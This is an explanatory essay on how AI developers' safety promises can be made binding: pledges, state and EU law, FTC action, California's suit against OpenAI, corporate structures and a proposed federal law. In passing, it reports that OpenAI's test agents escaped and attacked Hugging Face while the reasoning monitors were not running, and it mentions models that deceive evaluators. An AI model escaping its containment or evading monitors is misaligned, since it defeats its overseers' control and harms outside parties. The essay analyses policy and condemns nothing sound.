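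*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an article in The New Indian Express, points out that limits on the speed of AI development would also be harder to check than the American-Soviet limits on missiles, which satellites could count. The article describes a model of AI races by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In some of the model's cases, both sides would like to pause but each fears that the other will not. In others, both sides race, or the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up.

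### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, Anthropic would seldom have the clear lead that would require it to delay under its own policy. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier, and it chose this short, partial pause without having promised it.

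The delay was more informative than the September proposal because Anthropic did not wait for competitors. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

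The cost of the delay is harder to judge. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed eleven days earlier, rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the delay did not visibly hurt the share price. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is a modest test of that prediction, though Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

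Another of Anthropic's measures shows how much further a company might go if its competitors had to do the same. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a law covering everyone. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic was willing to wait alone.

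Amodei also hopes that competitors will adopt safety practices voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" needs no agreement and raises no obvious antitrust problem. But it works best for practices that attract staff or customers, and Amodei concedes that it works better for a company in the lead, and such a company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that other companies then join both the race towards safer practices and the race towards superintelligence.

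A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. As UA.News describes it, their proposal did not include a promise to delay like Anthropic's. Amodei concluded that only a law could make every company comply.

### A model of pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) examines an arrangement between a voluntary promise and a law that applies to everyone. Developers choose whether to sign a pledge to act safely. Only those who sign and then break the pledge are penalized, either by other developers or by an institution.

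In the underlying model, developers race for a large prize. Unsafe developers work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, so researchers call such models evolutionary.

Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and carries a risk r of disaster. In the time it takes to win one prize safely, two safe developers each earn half a prize on average. Two unsafe developers each earn 0.75 × (1 − r) of a prize in the same time, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. If r is above one-third, both developers therefore do better when both work safely.

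But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one always wins, and earns 1.5 × (1 − r) while the safe one gets nothing. If developers meet safe and unsafe rivals equally often, a safe developer averages 0.25 and an unsafe one 1.125 × (1 − r). Copying then favours unsafe work whenever the risk, r, is below about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would all be better off working safely, but competition pushes them to work unsafely.

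Penalties for all unsafe work can correct this, but they may also discourage fast work when the risk is below one-third and speed is beneficial. Han and colleagues found that voluntary pledges with penalties avoided this problem because developers could bind themselves when mutual safety was valuable and decline to pledge when it was not. The results were good across the short races that the study considered.

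The result depends on the model's definition of a good outcome. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, so with these numbers a 20 percent risk is worth taking. If the same disaster killed people outside the company, a government would want to prevent it even if every developer preferred to take the risk, and developers that stayed out of the pledge would be the main danger.

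The model also assumes that there are many developers and that they learn by copying one another. In fact, only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and they may have no chance to learn from a lost race. Most importantly, the model assumes that someone can detect and punish broken pledges. Anthropic's policy and the White House accord let companies choose what to promise, as the model does, but neither includes a penalty for breaking a promise.

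## How law, contracts and ownership can bind a developer

A treaty binds the states that join it. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, an American company that exceeded the cap would normally break no law until its own government made the cap domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by requiring each member to make the banned activities a crime for everyone on its territory and for its own citizens anywhere. Without a statute, only a licence, a contract or the company's own constitution, meaning the charter and agreements that determine who controls it, can bind a developer.

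### Developers beyond a law's reach

A developer can avoid a national rule on training within the country by training its models elsewhere. A rule on sales is harder to avoid. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. A developer will comply if its European sales are worth more than the cost of complying. Otherwise, it will leave the European market and keep building the same model for customers elsewhere.

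Some developers have no customers, staff or property in any country that has joined an agreement. Member countries can only pressure these developers' home governments or restrict the developers' supplies. The United States already limits exports of advanced chips made with American technology, even those from foreign factories.

Once a developer has published a model's weights and people have downloaded copies, it has little power to control or withdraw them, as the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. A regulator could still fine the developer, but the fine would not bring the copies back. To prevent harm from an open model, a rule has to apply before release or cover everyone who runs a copy.

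### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

Williams and Freund note that company safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, regularly summarise the risks from models it uses internally, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

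SB 53 largely leaves developers to decide how strict their safeguards will be. For example, a company that skips outside testing breaks the law only if its framework promised the tests. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it is following the framework.

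Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $1 million every eight minutes. Under the condition G ≤ p × L, a single fine of that size would deter only small breaches, even if the state were certain to discover them. Bad publicity could make L much larger, though, and one incident might involve several violations.

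New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban.

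Illinois's law is the first to require annual outside audits of large AI models, according to Beier and MacCarthy (2026) in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the law.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

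The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories.

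The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $16.8 billion every quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or about two thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

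These powers have gaps. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. The act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. SB 53 has weaker penalties but covers some risks from models that a company uses only internally.

### China's binding rules and its safety guidance

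China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Some companies must pass a security assessment and register their service before launch. After launch, they must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can order a company to correct a violation or suspend its service.

A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, covers the dangers that most worry safety researchers, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It also asks developers to check safety during training. But Zhao explains that the framework is only guidance. He adds that releasing a model's weights may not by itself count as providing a public service, in which case the binding rules might not apply. This matters because the leading open models are Chinese.

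### When a broken promise is deception

Consumer protection law can apply to a safety promise even where no AI law does. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A broken promise is not always deceptive, since the company may have intended to keep it. The FTC has a stronger case if the company never intended to keep the promise or went on advertising a safeguard after dropping it.

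Companies can also face legal action for changing a promise after people have relied on it. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons for children. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. By analogy, a developer would be safer announcing weaker protections for future customers than imposing them on people who had already provided their data.

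The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks that order. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The FTC had turned a loose public promise into a specific legal duty, but the penalty came eight years after the settlement.

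The FTC made its investigation of AI developers public on September 30, 2026. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), an official described it as an inquiry into the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR. On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. It asked for material on security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, Curi reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). With the marketing material, investigators can compare what the companies told customers with their internal records.

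The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company applied to sell shares to the public, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. By November 4, the agency had announced no legal action against either company.

A deception case would be awkward if the main victims of an AI incident were not customers. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was not caused by the company's belief in OpenAI's advertising. But the FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has used its powers against companies that failed to protect consumers' data. The FTC's chairman, Andrew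 Ferguson, has said that the records of recent incidents show AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, developers will find it harder to treat an attack as an accident for which nobody was responsible.

Including METR in the inquiry may lead companies to tell evaluators less if they expect regulators to obtain the information, although false answers would then also be riskier for them.

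### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the company has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved. A court can check a claim as specific as "constant oversight" against facts like these.

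The nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, so it does not require a broken promise. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had found. The company said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

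California had a financial reason to hesitate before suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A government that depends on an industry for revenue may struggle to threaten it credibly, so the lawsuit makes California's future threats somewhat easier to believe.

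### Security agreements as a model

A government can bind a company by contract when the company needs something from it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. It can allow a risky deal if the companies sign an agreement to reduce the risk. Connor Martin, who negotiated such agreements, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the law requires them to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

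An agreement with CFIUS may limit who can see sensitive data, require a government-approved security officer, and make the company pay for an outside monitor. The maximum penalty for a breach is now at least $5 million and can be as high as the value of the deal. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed that T-Mobile had paid $60 million after failing to prevent unauthorised access to data and being slow to report it.

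A similar contract with an AI developer could forbid staff to use a new model until an evaluator chosen or approved by the government had tested it. The government would also set deadlines and agree the penalties in advance. These terms would address several weaknesses of the White House accord, under which companies hire their own auditors.

CFIUS gets companies to sign agreements because the president can block their deals. It has no such leverage over a developer without a relevant foreign investor, so an AI version would need another source, such as federal contracts or permits for data centres. The agreements are also usually confidential. They may restrain a company well, but competitors deciding whether to slow down could not see the terms or whether the company was following them.

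The legal routes differ most in what they enforce and how much a breach can cost.

| Route | Who enforces it | What they can enforce | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The developer's own framework, plus reporting duties | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | Similar duties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
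| EU AI Act | European Commission | Safety duties set by law | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
| China's service rules | Chinese regulators | Duties on public AI services | Suspension of the service |
| US federal consumer law | FTC | The ban on deceptive or unfair practices | An order, with heavy penalties for breaking it |
| CFIUS agreement | US government | Terms negotiated with the company | $5 million or more, up to the value of the deal |

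### What a public benefit corporation promises

A developer can also restrain itself through its legal structure. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

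This structure protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it rarely forces them to do so. Courts give directors wide freedom in how they balance the two, and only shareholders can sue over that balance. In a listed company, they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. People harmed by a model can't sue the directors on this basis, though they may have other grounds for a lawsuit.

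Both companies therefore added bodies that are meant to put the mission ahead of investors.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so when it reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. California's attorney general, Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety. In decisions about safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' profits.

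The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors. Its safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's influence than its formal powers alone, though the public does not know which models were delayed or for how long.

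The committee's supervision of OpenAI's internal work is harder to judge. In June 2026, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that there was no need to stop the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about this at the time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff to check what the company tells it.

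The foundation and the company also share most of their directors. OpenAI had promised that at least two directors would serve only on the foundation's board, and it met that condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, points out that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still have duties to both organisations. OpenAI kept its promise, but doing so required only a small change.

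In an abstract posted on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that Delaware designed its benefit corporations for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose. OpenAI instead started with a mission and moved to a profit-making business, so Goldblatt thinks some of the statute's protections are triggered by the wrong events.

The attorneys general can partly make up for this because, unlike most outsiders, they can go to court if OpenAI breaks its concessions. But they could also agree to loosen those concessions. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do so before listing its shares (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

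### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The company can go to court to enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Members of the public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit, are not among those who can enforce it.

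The original design also let a large majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this a "kill switch" and consider it an advantage. They argue that overseers whom investors can't remove may overreach and defeat their own purpose. When independent directors at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's moved to end its sales in Israel in 2021, the parent company overrode them and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he soon returned, and several safety-minded directors and researchers left.

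Those are only two cases, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if its board had done nothing. But they show that a legal power can fail when its holder can't bear the consequences of using it. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but more than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave.

If the kill switch lets investors dismiss the trustees, the trustees can't credibly promise to block a profitable but dangerous model when investors strongly oppose blocking it.

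Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shifted power from outside investors to insiders. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Citing the filing, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that people who bought shares on the stock market will generally be unable to change the result of any vote. The special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the company that holds it.

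Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. If so, the trust would restrain the founders only as long as enough employees wanted it to. Needing their support is still a check, especially at a company whose staff often joined because of its reputation for safety, but it would be weakest in a dispute where founders and employees all stood to gain from their shares.

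Outsiders have also found the trust's rules hard to examine. In early October, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the trust agreement was not public and that the company's charter contained no way to override the trust without its consent. Any such power had to be in an agreement outsiders could not read.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
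| Who can replace directors? | The foundation, for the whole board | The trust, for a majority; the founders' share largely decides the rest |
| Who can sue to enforce the special arrangements? | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The company and some large, long-term shareholders, under the 2023 design |
| Who can loosen the rules? | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

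### Protecting people who report a breach

Enforcers can act only on breaches they know about, and employees often learn of a breach first. Suppose ten employees know that their company has skipped a promised test, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 40 percent. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 65 percent. This increases p in the condition for keeping a promise, without any new inspectors.

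SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the act to the authorities. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel and tell them what it is doing about their reports. An engineer who came across a problem while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality.

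That limit matters when a company breaks a promise without breaking the law. For example, an employee who revealed in 2024 that the superalignment team was not getting its promised computing power might have struggled to show that anything illegal had happened. A law that requires a company to follow its published framework makes more broken promises illegal, so it protects more of the people who report them.

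### Do companies promise less when promises are enforceable?

If a court can enforce a promise, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise less. OpenAI's two frameworks are some evidence of this. Its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before SB 53, and in May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code.

According to Not For Private Gain, the newer document is considerably weaker than the older framework. In the older framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model further if it reaches a critical level of capability, and to work with outside testers. The newer document leaves out the promise to stop and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, while the older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally.

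The timing fits the worry about enforcement. Some critics had claimed that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model in February 2026, and three months later the company had a narrower framework for legal purposes. But OpenAI may simply have written what the laws required, and it kept the older framework in place. In August, when a new model approached the critical level for hacking, OpenAI paused some of its training, although the narrower framework did not commit the company to stop.

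Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. If that framework contained its enforceable promises, Anthropic had less legal reason to weaken its voluntary policy, and it gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that enforcement makes companies cautious.

A shorter promise can protect the public better than a longer one. Suppose a company voluntarily promises ten safeguards but provides only six when nobody can enforce them. If a law leads it to promise seven and provide all seven, the public gains one safeguard. If the law instead leads it to promise and provide only four, the public loses two. Counting the promises doesn't show whether the public gained or lost, because that depends on how many safeguards the company provides.

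Lawmakers can limit the problem by setting a minimum, as the EU's AI Act does, so a developer can't escape a basic duty by leaving it out of its framework. SB 53 instead relies on customers, journalists and competitors to notice when a framework is thin. The law's ban on misleading statements may also cover some claims about voluntary policies. If so, a company with a modest legally required framework could still violate it by misrepresenting how it was following a more ambitious voluntary policy.

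### The dispute over a federal law

Congress has not passed a law on the risks from frontier AI. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would set standards and licensing rules for the evaluators.

On October 16, Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Developers could pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Hashim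 (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

The strongest criticism concerns how the government could stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but the draft does not mention the harm from failing to block it.

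The standard of proof could matter a lot. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm if released, and blocking its release would cause 50. The expected harm from release is 100, so blocking it is worthwhile, and would be at any chance above 5 percent. But if a judge interpreted "imminent danger" to mean that a disaster was more likely than not, the company could still release the model.

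Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Beier and MacCarthy explain that the government had used its powers over exports as a "kill switch", with no public standard for when it could do so. They want Congress to hold those powers to the same standards as the rest of AI law. Anthropic's draft would prevent any other federal agency from halting a model on its own.

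A company is more likely to invest in safety if it knows what the government will punish. If officials can shut down a model for any reason, keeping a safety promise gives the company little protection. Court review can therefore strengthen the incentive to comply. Congress could provide it without making a dangerous model so hard to block, for example by letting the department suspend a model for a few days while a judge considers the case.

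Both bills would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules as the technology changed. Hashim still considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, escapes from containment and AI that automates AI research. Bullock called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall but "pretty reasonable", and said it was more than other leading developers had done.

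Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law. After the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company still held that view and would revise its draft bill. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as wanting to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz still considered this unacceptable because he thought the draft lacked the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had set as its condition for overriding state laws.
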